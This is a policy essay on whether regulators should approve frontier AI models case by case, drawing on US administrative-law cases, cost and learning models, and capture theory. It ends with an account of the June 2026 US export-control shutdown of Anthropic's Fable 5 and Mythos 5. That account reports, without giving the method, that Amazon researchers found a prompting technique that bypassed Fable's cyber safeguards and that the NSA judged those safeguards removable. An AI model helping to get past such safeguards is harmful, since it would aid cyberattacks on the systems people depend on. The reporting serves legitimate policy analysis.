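# Approving frontier AI models case by case while their risks are poorly understood

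## What case-by-case approval is and how it differs from writing rules first

Under case-by-case approval, a regulator decides on each new product individually, using a broad legal test such as "safe" or "in the public interest", before anyone has written detailed rules for products of that kind. US agencies have at some stage regulated nuclear reactors, aircraft, medical products and exchange-traded funds this way. In 2026 the US government reviewed several frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) before their release, and the method became a realistic option for AI too. When a developer wants to release a model and the regulator has no settled test for "safe enough", the regulator can write a rule, decide that one case, or wait.

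In a hypothetical case, a developer called Dunmore has trained a model that finds security flaws in software better than anything on the market. Companies could use it to repair their systems, but criminals could use it to break in. The law requires the regulator to allow a release if the model is "safe enough for the public", but doesn't define that phrase. Nobody has decided which tests the model should pass, what score counts as a pass, or how well its safeguards must hold up against a determined user.

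To write a rule, the regulator has to put numbers on all of this now, for every developer and with very little experience, whereas deciding Dunmore's case requires an answer for only one model. Whether waiting is cautious depends on what the law allows in the meantime. Dunmore can release its model while the regulator waits, unless the law requires permission first. US drug law does require permission. Since 1938, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), manufacturers have had to prove to the regulator that a new drug is safe, and the regulator must refuse if it has too little information to tell.

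Even the class of products is hard to define for AI. In late July 2026, the White House was reportedly close to finishing a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, wrote that the open questions included what counts as a frontier model and whether the framework was truly voluntary.

### Rules, approvals, conditions and precedents

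A rule is a general requirement that a regulator sets in advance for everyone it covers. For example, a rule might require every model to refuse 99% of the harmful requests in a named test. Developers can comply with some rules without getting permission before a release. California, New York and Illinois, for instance, have passed frontier AI laws that center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

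An approval is a decision about one applicant's product. A condition is a requirement the regulator attaches to one approval, such as a safeguard, a test or a limit on who may use the product. For example, the regulator might let Dunmore release its model on condition that only vetted security firms use it for the first three months, and that condition would bind only Dunmore.

American law makes much the same distinction. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, a "license" includes an approval, and "licensing" includes attaching conditions to a license. The National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act* places licensing under "orders", which agencies issue by adjudication, rather than under rulemaking. Adjudication is sometimes close to a trial, but the term also covers licensing and granting benefits, as Deacon (2024) points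 out in *Chenery II Revisited*.

A precedent is an earlier decision that a regulator follows in later cases, or that others expect it to follow, whether or not the law requires it to. Suppose a rival, Pell, applies to release a similar model six months after Dunmore's approval, and the regulator asks Pell to vet its users in the same way. The Dunmore decision has then become a precedent, with Dunmore as the first applicant and Pell as a follow-on applicant.

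A decision in one company's case has less legal force than a rule, according to four justices of the U.S. Supreme Court in *National Labor Relations Board v. Wyman-Gordon Co* (1969). The National Labor Relations Board, which oversees union elections, had announced while deciding an earlier dispute that employers must give unions the names and addresses of eligible voters. It applied the requirement only to future elections, not to the companies in that dispute. The four justices thought this was an improper attempt to make a rule without following the procedure for rules. They wrote that individual decisions "may serve as precedents", but that the public at large need not obey them as rules. Wyman-Gordon still had to hand over its list because the board had ordered it to do so in its own case. Three other justices saw nothing wrong with the earlier announcement. On the four justices' view,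 the Dunmore decision binds Pell only when the regulator makes the same demand of Pell directly, though Pell's lawyers will have read the decision long before then.

Deacon argues that agencies make policy in this way whether they mean to or not. An agency has to give reasons for its decisions and treat like cases alike, so its reasons for approving Dunmore's model become the starting point for judging Pell's.

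### The legal basis in the United States

The leading authority is *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947), in which the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a decision by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company, needed the SEC's approval to reorganize. While its plans were pending, its managers bought preferred stock that would have given them more than a tenth of the new company's common stock. No law or rule forbade the purchases, and the SEC accepted that the managers had acted in good faith. But it refused to approve the plan unless they gave up the shares for what they had paid plus interest. It based this condition on the statute's broad requirement that plans be "fair and equitable", because it believed that managers who trade in a company's stock while steering its reorganization have a conflict of interest.

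The managers' side argued that the SEC could at most write a rule for future reorganizations, and had to let this one through. The Court disagreed. The SEC had an application in front of it and had to grant or deny it, whether or not it had spelled out its standards beforehand. The opinion gave three reasons why an agency needs the power to decide individually:

- a problem may arise that the agency could not reasonably have foreseen;
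- the agency may have too little experience to turn a tentative judgment into "a hard and fast rule";
- the problem may be so specialized and so varied that no general rule can capture it.

Dunmore's release fits all of these fairly well. The regulator did not expect a model this good at finding flaws, it has judged few others, and the danger in the next application may lie in biology instead of computer security. Inexperience is the most important ground for frontier AI, and the economic argument for deciding one model at a time builds on it.

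The Court still preferred rules, saying that agencies should use them to fill the gaps in a statute "as much as possible". In a dissent that critics still cite, Justice Robert Jackson mocked the majority for deferring to the SEC's accumulated experience with a problem that the agency had never met before. His deeper complaint was that the SEC had a "power to decide without law", because it could take the managers' shares or overlook the purchases as it chose and keep its reasons "locked in its own breast".

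Later courts have mostly followed the majority. In *National Labor Relations Board v. Bell Aerospace Co.* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the labor board could decide case by case if the employees who buy a company's supplies counted as managers. It held that the choice of method belongs first to the agency, though a court might step in if the agency abused that discretion. The Court saw no abuse here. It thought individual decisions were especially suitable because buyers' duties differ so much between companies that a general standard would hardly help. It also noted that nobody faced fines or new liability for having relied in good faith on the board's earlier decisions. An agency that used an individual case to punish such reliance would have more trouble defending its choice.

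The 2025 decision on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is closer to AI because it concerned permission to sell a new product. The law lets the FDA authorize a new tobacco product only if it is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". More than 500 companies applied to sell over 6.5 million e-cigarette products. After the FDA turned down two makers of flavored liquids, they complained that it had never told them clearly what evidence to submit. The justices agreed that the FDA's guidance had been largely noncommittal, but held unanimously that the agency could work out what the statute's comparative standard meant as it evaluated applications. The Regulatory Review's *Nothing to See Here, Move Along* (2025) describes this as the FDA's ordinary practice and finds the reasoning unremarkable, but considers it important that a unanimous Court endorsed it.

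The Court left open whether the tobacco statute or the Administrative Procedure Act had required the FDA to write rules first. Lawson and Postell (2024) argue that lawyers read far too much into *Chenery*, an opinion that only four justices joined, and that lawmaking through individual decisions is constitutionally doubtful enough to deserve a presumption against it. Deacon defends the doctrine but grants that rules are plausibly the better tool in many circumstances. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) observed in its Recommendation 91-5 that most major agencies had come to prefer rulemaking, with the labor board as the exception. A statute that expressly required a regulator to approve AI models one at a time would resolve most of the procedural doubt, but not the constitutional objection.

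### What an individual decision usually lacks

A federal agency that wants to make a rule must normally announce the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Under the *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, any interested person may then submit data, views or arguments. The agency must consider them, explain the basis and purpose of the final rule, and generally publish it at least 30 days before it takes effect. The exceptions include rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function, which a regulator might try to invoke if it treated powerful models as a security matter. Courts read these exceptions narrowly, according to a 1981 appeals court ruling cited in the Administrative Conference of the United States' guide to the act.

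Individual decisions usually come with much less. Deacon describes many of them as informal, meaning that the Act does not require anything like a trial, and practice varies a great deal. In the Dunmore case, the only participants may be Dunmore and the regulator. Pell will probably face the same conditions later, and a hospital may depend on software that the model can break into. But unless some other law gives them a right to be heard, the regulator does not have to tell either of them about the decision before making it.

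In *Bell Aerospace* the Court conceded that a rulemaking would have let the labor board collect informed views from across industry and labor, but it was satisfied that the board would hear from the people most directly affected, the buyers and their employer. That reasoning is easier to accept for a dispute over one company's purchasing staff than for a model that millions of people may use or be harmed by. The Open Casebook page on the subject adds that separate decisions may leave competitors arguing about what the law allows, which a rule would settle.

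A regulator can give outsiders more of a hearing than the law requires. Before announcing its voter-list requirement in 1966, the labor board invited employer groups and trade unions to file briefs and present arguments. The four justices in *Wyman-Gordon* thought this a poor substitute for rulemaking because the board had notified only selected organizations, though it still included more parties than a private negotiation would have.

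The regulator also cannot change its position at will between Dunmore and Pell. In the e-cigarette case, the Court restated that an agency departing from its existing policy must show that it knows it is changing position, give good reasons, and consider those who seriously relied on the old policy. Pell can enforce these requirements in court if it can find out what the old policy was.

### Approval, enforcement and flexible standards

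People often run together three ways of dealing with a risky product that no detailed rule yet covers.

Under approval before release, Dunmore may not put its model on the market until the regulator agrees. *Certified Safe* (2024), which urges governments to consider such a regime for frontier AI, calls it "approval regulation". A regulator can also grant approval by checking each product against a long published list of detailed rules. Approval is case by case, in the sense used here, only while no such list exists. A current US proposal for an approval requirement is the MONITOR Act, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes as a full licensing regime in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

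Under enforcement after harm, Dunmore releases its model without seeking approval. If criminals then use it to shut down a hospital, the government investigates and may seek a penalty. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can work this way. When it condemns one company's conduct as unfair or deceptive, it warns others that similar conduct is likely to break the law. Enforcement, like approval, proceeds one case at a time and produces precedents, which is probably why people confuse the two. But under enforcement the product is already in use, and the government normally has to show that the company did wrong, rather than the company having to show that its product is safe.

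A flexible standard is a rule in open-ended words, such as a duty to take reasonable care. It applies to both Dunmore and Pell from the day it takes effect. Each has to judge for itself what care requires, and may learn only in court that it judged badly. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft in which Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies. As the title indicates, the draft also contained a power to block models. That power is closer to approval, but on its own it leaves the developer free to go ahead unless the government acts.

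Approval before release carries three worries. The one critics raise most readily is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. This can happen without bribery, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes regulated firms subtly shaping rules to suit their business. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers AI especially exposed to capture because the technology moves fast, the companies know more than their regulators, and a few of them hold most of the resources. The second worry is that the regulator may be inconsistent, treating Dunmore and Pell differently for no reason that either can discover. The third is that it may treat them too much alike, so that terms Dunmore negotiated to fit its own model and budget become the terms Pell has to meet.

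## The argument from limited knowledge and the objections to it

A regulator that knows little about a product will probably write a bad rule for it. Spelled out, this argument from inexperience, which the Supreme Court accepted in *Chenery*, has five premises:

1. The regulator knows too little to write a rule that would fit most of the models it will have to judge.
2. It can judge one model in front of it more accurately than it can judge a whole class in advance.
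3. Few similar models will come up for decision before its knowledge improves.
4. Each decision teaches it something useful for the next.
5. It can correct an early mistake before the mistake does great harm or spreads to later decisions.

If all five hold, the regulator should decide individually for now and write rules once it knows more.

Limited knowledge hurts case-by-case approval as well as general rules, so the argument is weaker than it can look. If the regulator can't predict what kinds of model developers will build next year, a rule written today may miss most of them, whereas a decision on a submitted model requires no such prediction. But if nobody can tell whether a model's safeguards will hold against a determined user, the regulator will be guessing even with the model in front of it. Case-by-case approval therefore helps a lot when models vary, but much less when the regulator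 can't reliably measure the danger of any of them.

### What rules and decisions cost

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, set out the usual economic analysis of this choice. In his account, officials settle the content of a rule before people act, and the content of a standard afterwards, when they judge what someone did. A rule costs more to write because officials have to research situations that may never come up. A standard costs more each time someone applies it, so a rule becomes more attractive the more often a situation recurs.

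Case-by-case approval resembles a standard here, except that the decision comes before release. Even so, Dunmore has already paid to train the model by the time the company applies for approval.

In simplified form, Kaplow's comparison fits on one line. A rule is better when

R + N(r + e) < N(s + f)

R is the cost of writing the rule, and N is the number of similar cases. Applying the rule to one case costs r, and deciding one case individually costs s. The expected cost of error per case is e under the rule and f under individual decisions. Errors include refusing a harmless model and approving a dangerous one.

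In an invented example, writing a rule costs $20 million and applying it costs $1 million per case. Because the regulator knows so little, the rule's errors cost another $5 million per case. An individual decision costs $4 million, plus $3 million in errors. For six similar models, the rule costs 20 + 6 × (1 + 5) = $56 million, while individual decisions cost 6 × (4 + 3) = $42 million. Individual decisions stay cheaper until there are 20 cases, when the two approaches cost the same.

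| Situation | Cost of a rule | Cost of individual decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Six cases, little knowledge | 56 | 42 |
| Six cases, and the later five copy a mistake in the first | 56 | 62 |
| As above, but copying also saves work | 56 | 47 |
| Twenty cases, little knowledge | 140 | 140 |
| Twenty cases, better knowledge | 60 | 140 |

Now suppose that the regulator makes a mistake with Dunmore and repeats it with Pell and four others, at an extra cost of 4 each time. Individual decisions then cost 62, which is more than the rule costs. The regulator can't know beforehand whether its first decision will be a mistake, so the choice depends on how likely one is. With six cases, individual decisions are still the better choice unless that chance exceeds 70%. With twelve cases the limit drops to about 18%, because the regulator could repeat the mistake in eleven later decisions and the rule costs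 only slightly more than individual decisions even without a mistake.

Copying also saves regulators work. If relying on the Dunmore decision cuts the cost of each later decision from 4 to 1, the total falls to 47. Deciding case by case is then once again cheaper than the rule, even though all six decisions are wrong in the same way.

Better knowledge strengthens the case for a rule more than a larger number of models does. Suppose experience cuts the cost of the rule's errors from 5 to 1 per case, and twenty similar models come up. The rule then costs 60 in total, and individual decisions cost 140. Without the reduction in errors, both would cost 140. Experience should improve individual decisions too, but even if it made them perfect, twenty of them would cost 80.

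The premise that similar cases are few therefore depends on what counts as similar. N includes only the models that one rule could sensibly cover. If a regulator receives twelve applications in a year and each raises a different danger, N is close to 1 for each danger and a rule is not worth writing, but if it receives twelve near-copies of Dunmore's model, it has good reason to write the rule early. A regulator can't find N just by counting forthcoming releases, and one that prefers a particular method can easily describe the models as more or less alike than they are.

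### How a regulator learns from its cases

The comparison so far treats knowledge as arriving on its own. Economists and political scientists have studied how decision-makers might learn from the cases they decide. They mostly write about courts, but an agency that decides applications one by one faces much the same problem.

*A Theory of Rational Jurisprudence* (Baker and Mezzetti, 2010) models a court that wants the right answer every time but has limited resources. Activities lie on a line from 0 to 1, and those above a certain threshold do more harm than good, but the court doesn't know where the threshold is. From earlier cases it may know, for example, that activities up to 0.2 are acceptable and those from 0.8 upward aren't. When a new case falls in between, the court can investigate it fully, at a cost C, and learn the right answer. Or it can decide by comparison with an earlier case,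 which costs nothing but may lead to an error, with a loss of L.

This court never investigates every case, however small C is. A case at 0.21 is so close to the accepted one at 0.2 that the chance of error is too small to justify an investigation. The chance of error is highest halfway between the known cases, where it reaches one half, so an investigation saves at most L/2 in the case itself. If C is no more than L/2, the court keeps learning until it finds the threshold. If C is higher, only the benefit to future cases can justify an investigation. That benefit shrinks as the uncertain stretch gets shorter, so the court eventually stops investigating and keeps a rule it knows is imperfect.

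This gives the regulator a rough test. If a proper review of Pell's AI model costs $4 million, the court in the theoretical model would keep learning as long as a wrong answer costs at least $8 million. A wrong answer about an AI model that could help criminals shut down a hospital would easily cost that much. A regulator of such AI models should rely on precedent sparingly, especially at the start, because the theoretical court reads its earlier decisions more narrowly the less it knows.

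Baker and Mezzetti also find, surprisingly, that a court may decide the same facts differently at different times because it has learned something in between. Their example is a sand pit where trespassers hurt themselves. The court has held the owner liable to preschool children who got past a badly kept fence (a case at 0.8) but not to drunken teenagers who got past a tall fence with warning signs (0.2). For the time being, it decides everything above 0.6 by analogy with the preschoolers. Then some eleven-year-olds climb a fence of above-average height, a case at 0.58. The court investigates and finds the owner not liable. From then on, it treats a similar case with ten-year-olds, at 0.62, like the eleven-year-olds' case, though before that investigation it would have held the owner liable. According to the published version (Baker and Mezzetti 2012), such inconsistencies become less likely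 as the court learns more.

If the regulator is easier on Pell than it was on Dunmore, that alone doesn't prove the inconsistency that critics fear, because the regulator may have learned something between the two cases. But Dunmore can tell learning from favoritism only if the regulator publishes what it learned.

A single threshold is probably too simple for most technologies. *Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World* (Callander and Clark, 2017) instead assumes that the right answer follows a general trend as the facts change, but wanders randomly above and below it in a pattern called Brownian motion. Similar facts usually lead to similar results, with the occasional surprise. A lower court in this model can't work out the right answer itself, so it estimates the answer by drawing a straight line between the nearest precedents on either side.

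The model gives exact figures for how uncertain that guess is. If σ² measures how erratic the pattern is and two precedents are ten units apart, the variance of the guess (a measure of its uncertainty) is 0.9σ² one unit from either precedent and 2.5σ² halfway between them. Beyond the last precedent, there is no second precedent to draw the line to, so the variance grows by σ² with every unit. Five units out it is 5σ², twice as high as at the halfway point. When a developer seeks approval for an AI model more capable than any before it, the decision falls in this region, so earlier approvals give the least help with the models that probably worry the regulator most.

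Learning in this model is also path-dependent, meaning that what the court learns depends on which cases it heard earlier and how they turned out. If the court has accepted two activities and then finds that one between them is unacceptable, it has to make an exception with a boundary on each side. Later cases can shift those boundaries but can't remove them, so the law may become more complicated but never simpler. Callander and Clark also prove that the court will eventually stop hearing new cases, with most possible activities still unexamined. A regulator that must answer every application can't stop deciding, but it can stop investigating and keep copying its earlier decisions.

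New kinds of facts can reopen a settled question. Callander and Clark mention the beaches of Maine, where courts had more or less settled private owners' rights under a 1647 ordinance. The question came back in the 1980s, they suggest because large numbers of people had started visiting beaches for leisure. In a fast-moving technology, new kinds of facts should reopen questions sooner, which makes permanent stagnation less likely than the model implies.

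A regulator can depart from an earlier decision by distinguishing it, which means leaving that decision in place and pointing to a relevant difference in the new case. For example, the regulator might have made Dunmore vet its users, while Pell's model is just as capable but runs only on computers without an internet connection. The regulator could drop the vetting for Pell and give the lack of a connection as its reason. Its standard would then take account of both capability and internet connection. In *The Evolution of Common Law*, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007) find that this process improves the law on average, even when judges pursue personal agendas. Judges with different views add different distinctions, so their biases tend to cancel out and the law becomes more precise. They call this the Cardozo theorem, after the American judge Benjamin Cardozo.

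Overruling, where a court replaces the old rule altogether, does worse. In a second paper, *Overruling and the Instability of Law* (2007), the same economists find that it produces unstable rules that rarely become efficient. If these results apply to AI regulation, a regulator should prefer adding distinctions to its early decisions over starting again whenever its leadership changes. But the theorem depends on judges having different views, and views may vary much less within a single agency under one head.

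Evidence from real courts is less encouraging. In *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, Niblett, Posner and Shleifer followed 465 appeal decisions by US state courts between 1970 and 2005 that applied the economic loss rule, which limits lawsuits over purely financial harm, to construction disputes. After 35 years the law hadn't settled, and it had developed differently in different states. A national regulator has an advantage over fifty separate court systems because it can look at all its decisions together and issue a rule. But the finding gives reason to doubt that waiting for enough cases will produce a good standard.

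### What refusals hide

The models of learning all assume, generously, that a court that investigates a case finds out the right answer whichever way it decides. A regulator often doesn't find out if it refuses a model. If it approves Dunmore's model and criminals use the model to attack hospitals, everybody learns of the mistake. If it refuses, nobody sees what would have happened. The model might have helped thousands of companies repair their software without doing any harm, but the refusal looks just as sensible as it would if the model were dangerous.

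A regulator tends to find out when it has wrongly approved a model, but not when it has wrongly refused one. Baker and Mezzetti note that occasional errors in a court's investigations would cancel out over time, provided the average decision was informative. This is less reassuring when a regulator refuses models, because the errors that refusals hide are all errors of excessive caution. A regulator that learns only from visible failures will probably become stricter than the evidence justifies.

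Conditions cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose Dunmore vets its users for three months and nothing goes wrong. The regulator can't tell whether the vetting kept criminals out or criminals had no interest in the model. It therefore has no obvious reason to drop the condition for Pell, and a precaution that began as a guess becomes standard practice.

A regulator can reduce the problem by deliberately varying its conditions. For example, it could let Pell admit a wider group of users than Dunmore did and compare the results. But it would then be treating similar applicants differently in order to learn, and Dunmore may challenge that in court.

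### Releases that nobody can undo

The last premise is that the regulator can correct its mistakes in time. That is plausible if Dunmore runs the model on its own computers and sells access, because the regulator can then order Dunmore to stop. But it is false if Dunmore publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can then copy them, and withdrawing the approval won't delete the copies.

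In a second invented example, a release brings benefits of 10 if the model is safe and causes harm of 30 if it isn't, and the regulator puts the chance that it is unsafe at 20%. Approving a permanent release at once has a positive expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Suppose a limited trial would reveal whether the model is safe, and the delay would lose 1 unit of value whatever the result. Approving the model only if it passes the trial then has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, which is 5 more than approving at once.

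If the regulator could withdraw an unsafe model after only 3 units of harm, immediate approval would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 7.4, slightly more than running the trial first. Learning by doing therefore makes sense for products that can be withdrawn. For other products, the regulator has to learn before approval, through tests and restricted access. Real trials also reveal less than the one in this example, since a few vetted users may never try what a determined criminal would.

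### The pull of a vivid first case

The objections so far concern how much a regulator can learn from a case. The legal scholar Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), argues that a regulator may learn the wrong thing. He thinks a real dispute may do more to distort the law than to improve it, though lawyers have long believed that real disputes make for better law because the judge can see what a rule would do to real people.

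Schauer reasons that a rule covers many future cases, so whoever makes it has to imagine what most of them will look like. Someone with one case in front of them tends to assume that the rest will resemble it. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic: people judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Someone who buys insurance a week after a hurricane will tend to overestimate the chance of another, although last week's storm is almost no evidence about the next ten years. Holmes, the American judge, warned that great cases and hard cases make bad law, and Schauer suspects that ordinary cases do too.

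On Schauer's account, a regulator can't avoid influencing later decisions by declining to announce a rule. If it gives a reason, that reason is always more general than the decision it supports, and later decision-makers take it seriously. Schauer checked the 222 briefs that lawyers filed in the U.S. Supreme Court in the last three months of 2004, and every one quoted an earlier decision of the Court. His argument also applies to administrative agencies, where he observes that a single event often prompts a rule.

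Suppose Dunmore applies for approval of a model that finds flaws in banking software, a week after hackers rob a bank. The regulator responds to the robbery by building its conditions around banks. It then applies the same conditions to Pell's model, even though that model is better at finding flaws in hospital equipment.

In a reply, *Judges as Rulemakers*, Sherwin finds Schauer's account of these risks very persuasive but thinks his overall verdict on the common law may be too severe. Another answer is that vivid cases also mislead people outside the courts. The hurricane misleads the insurance buyer, and a legislature that acts after a scandal has a vivid case in mind. The fair comparison is with a rule-writer who has surveyed the whole class, but under the first premise no such survey is possible yet. Schauer presents his point as a challenge to one common argument for making law through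 cases, and accepts that there are others.

His objection is strongest when the regulator treats its first decision as a template. It is somewhat weaker if the regulator lists the facts about Dunmore that led to each condition and checks whether they are also present when Pell applies. This is the practice of distinguishing again, and it takes nearly as much work as a fresh decision. In terms of the first example, the regulator gives up part of the saving from copying to avoid copying a mistake.

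### Applicants who plan for the next case

In Callander and Clark's theory, the high court chooses to hear the cases that will teach the lower courts most. An approval regulator instead reviews whatever developers submit. Developers choose which model to submit, when to submit it and whether to withdraw it, and they may make these choices with more than one approval in mind.

Marc Galanter, an American law professor, described this kind of advantage in his 1974 essay *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*. He divided litigants into "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, and "repeat players", who go often. Someone injured in a car crash wants the best possible result in that case. An insurance company with thousands of similar claims also cares about the law that courts will apply to the rest of them. It can settle the claims that might set a bad precedent and fight the ones likely to set a good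 one. After enough years, the precedents favor insurers, even if every judge decides every case honestly.

Dunmore could do something similar. It might first submit a weak model, accept light conditions, and then argue that its much stronger successor is the same sort of product. Or it might volunteer for an expensive safeguard that it has already built and Pell hasn't. It also knows what each safeguard would cost it, and the regulator doesn't, so it can exaggerate the cost of conditions it dislikes. A single firm has less to gain from such exaggeration under a general rule.

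Niblett and colleagues found that the relative economic power of the two sides influenced how the law developed in the construction cases. This gives some support to Galanter's account, but it doesn't show that powerful parties picked their cases with precedents in mind, since they may just have hired better lawyers.

The parallel with approvals is imperfect. Galanter's repeat players often face opponents who will never return to court, whereas a regulator sees every application and has its own interest in the precedents. Rival developers are repeat players too. If Pell can comment before the regulator decides on Dunmore's model, it will point out any condition that only Dunmore can meet. The people a release might harm are in the weakest position, because they usually aren't applicants and have no reason to follow other applications.

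### Capture of decisions and capture of rules

Strategic applicants can distort decisions even if the regulator is loyal to the public, and the economist George Stigler doubted that regulators are. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. A few firms with a lot at stake will organize and lobby, while each member of the public has too little at stake to pay attention. Firms especially want protection from new competitors. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly which routes in the United States, hadn't admitted a new major airline since its creation in 1938.

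The airline board gave permission one applicant at a time, so the example counts against case-by-case approval. A body that can refuse any newcomer under a broad test such as "the public interest" can shut out all of them without writing a rule that excludes them. Dunmore would have an obvious interest in such a regulator once it had its own approval.

But Stigler's evidence also includes written rules. In the early 1930s, American states limited the weight of trucks, which had begun to take business from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but just 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. These limits were public and applied to every truck, yet they favored the railroads. Incumbents can shape a written rule as well as an individual decision, so the risk of capture doesn't by itself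 settle which method to use.

The risk of capture does affect how a regulator should make individual decisions. If a proposed rule favored Dunmore, its rival Pell could at least object in advance. If Dunmore negotiates a condition in private, Pell has nothing to object to until its own application is under way. However, a captured rule harms the whole industry at once, while a captured decision affects other cases only to the extent that later officials choose to follow it. The regulator can remove most of the disadvantage of private negotiation by publishing its reasons and hearing from rivals and the public before it decides, although this makes decisions somewhat slower.

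Capture can also delay the move from individual decisions to rules. The argument from limited knowledge supports individual decisions only until the regulator knows enough to write a good rule. In the invented figures, once the rule's errors cost 1 per case instead of 5, a rule is cheaper from the fifth case onward. But Dunmore already has its approval and may gain nothing from a clear rule that makes Pell's entry cheaper. Officials may also prefer to keep their discretion. A captured regulator can keep saying that it knows too little, and outsiders who haven't seen its decisions will find that hard to dispute.

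## The US clearance of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic, an American AI company, to shut down its two most powerful models worldwide. The department withdrew the order eighteen days later. It did not explain either decision in any detail, so outsiders have had to piece together what happened from leaked letters, testimony to Congress and Anthropic's own announcements.

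### The order of June 2 and the release of June 9

President Donald Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), ten days before the shutdown. The order gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would designate a model a "covered frontier model". They had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials.

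Nothing in that part of Trump's order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the Congressional Research Service (2026) warned that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers stayed out or if the review was too short to find the risks.

Anthropic released its models on June 9, only a week into the departments' 60 days, so the threshold and the framework probably didn't exist yet. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to organizations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's invitation-only program for cyber defense.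 About 200 firms had access to Mythos through the program in early June, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that before the launch it had worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together with its own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards. The company also says that the government explicitly approved the release, according to Axios's *They screwed us* (2026). Several people told Fox Business that officials had made clear the release would be the first test case for the new order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Both accounts rest on what the parties told reporters, so it is hard to tell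 what officials approved or what they expected in return.

### The shutdown

The warning came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed some of its safeguards and led it to identify software flaws. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the finding. White House officials asked the NSA to help review it, and the agency replied that Fable's safeguards could be removed, as Wired reported in *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

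Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable, one of them told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

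Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a license before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could access the models. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter didn't restrict.

The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic could have avoided the export controls. A senior White House official told Politico that they were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the bypass as no serious risk and refused to fix it, according to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked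 to concerns about Chinese access*. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything and hadn't received any details. Both accounts may be partly true, because a company with 90 minutes to withdraw its main product will want to see the evidence first, and officials who already have the NSA's answer may take that as a refusal.

### A letter to one company

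Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confidentially tell one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect at once, without public comment. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The result was case-by-case approval, but unlike in Dunmore's case, Commerce first stopped models that were already on the market and then decided whether to let them back.

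*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald). The second is the export regulations, which let BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

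Lawyers found the letter novel in several ways. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology, or treated remote access as an export. Someone who uses Fable over the internet receives its answers but not its weights. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it. Lutnick also applied the rule on military intelligence, which concerns particular countries, to foreigners from every country.

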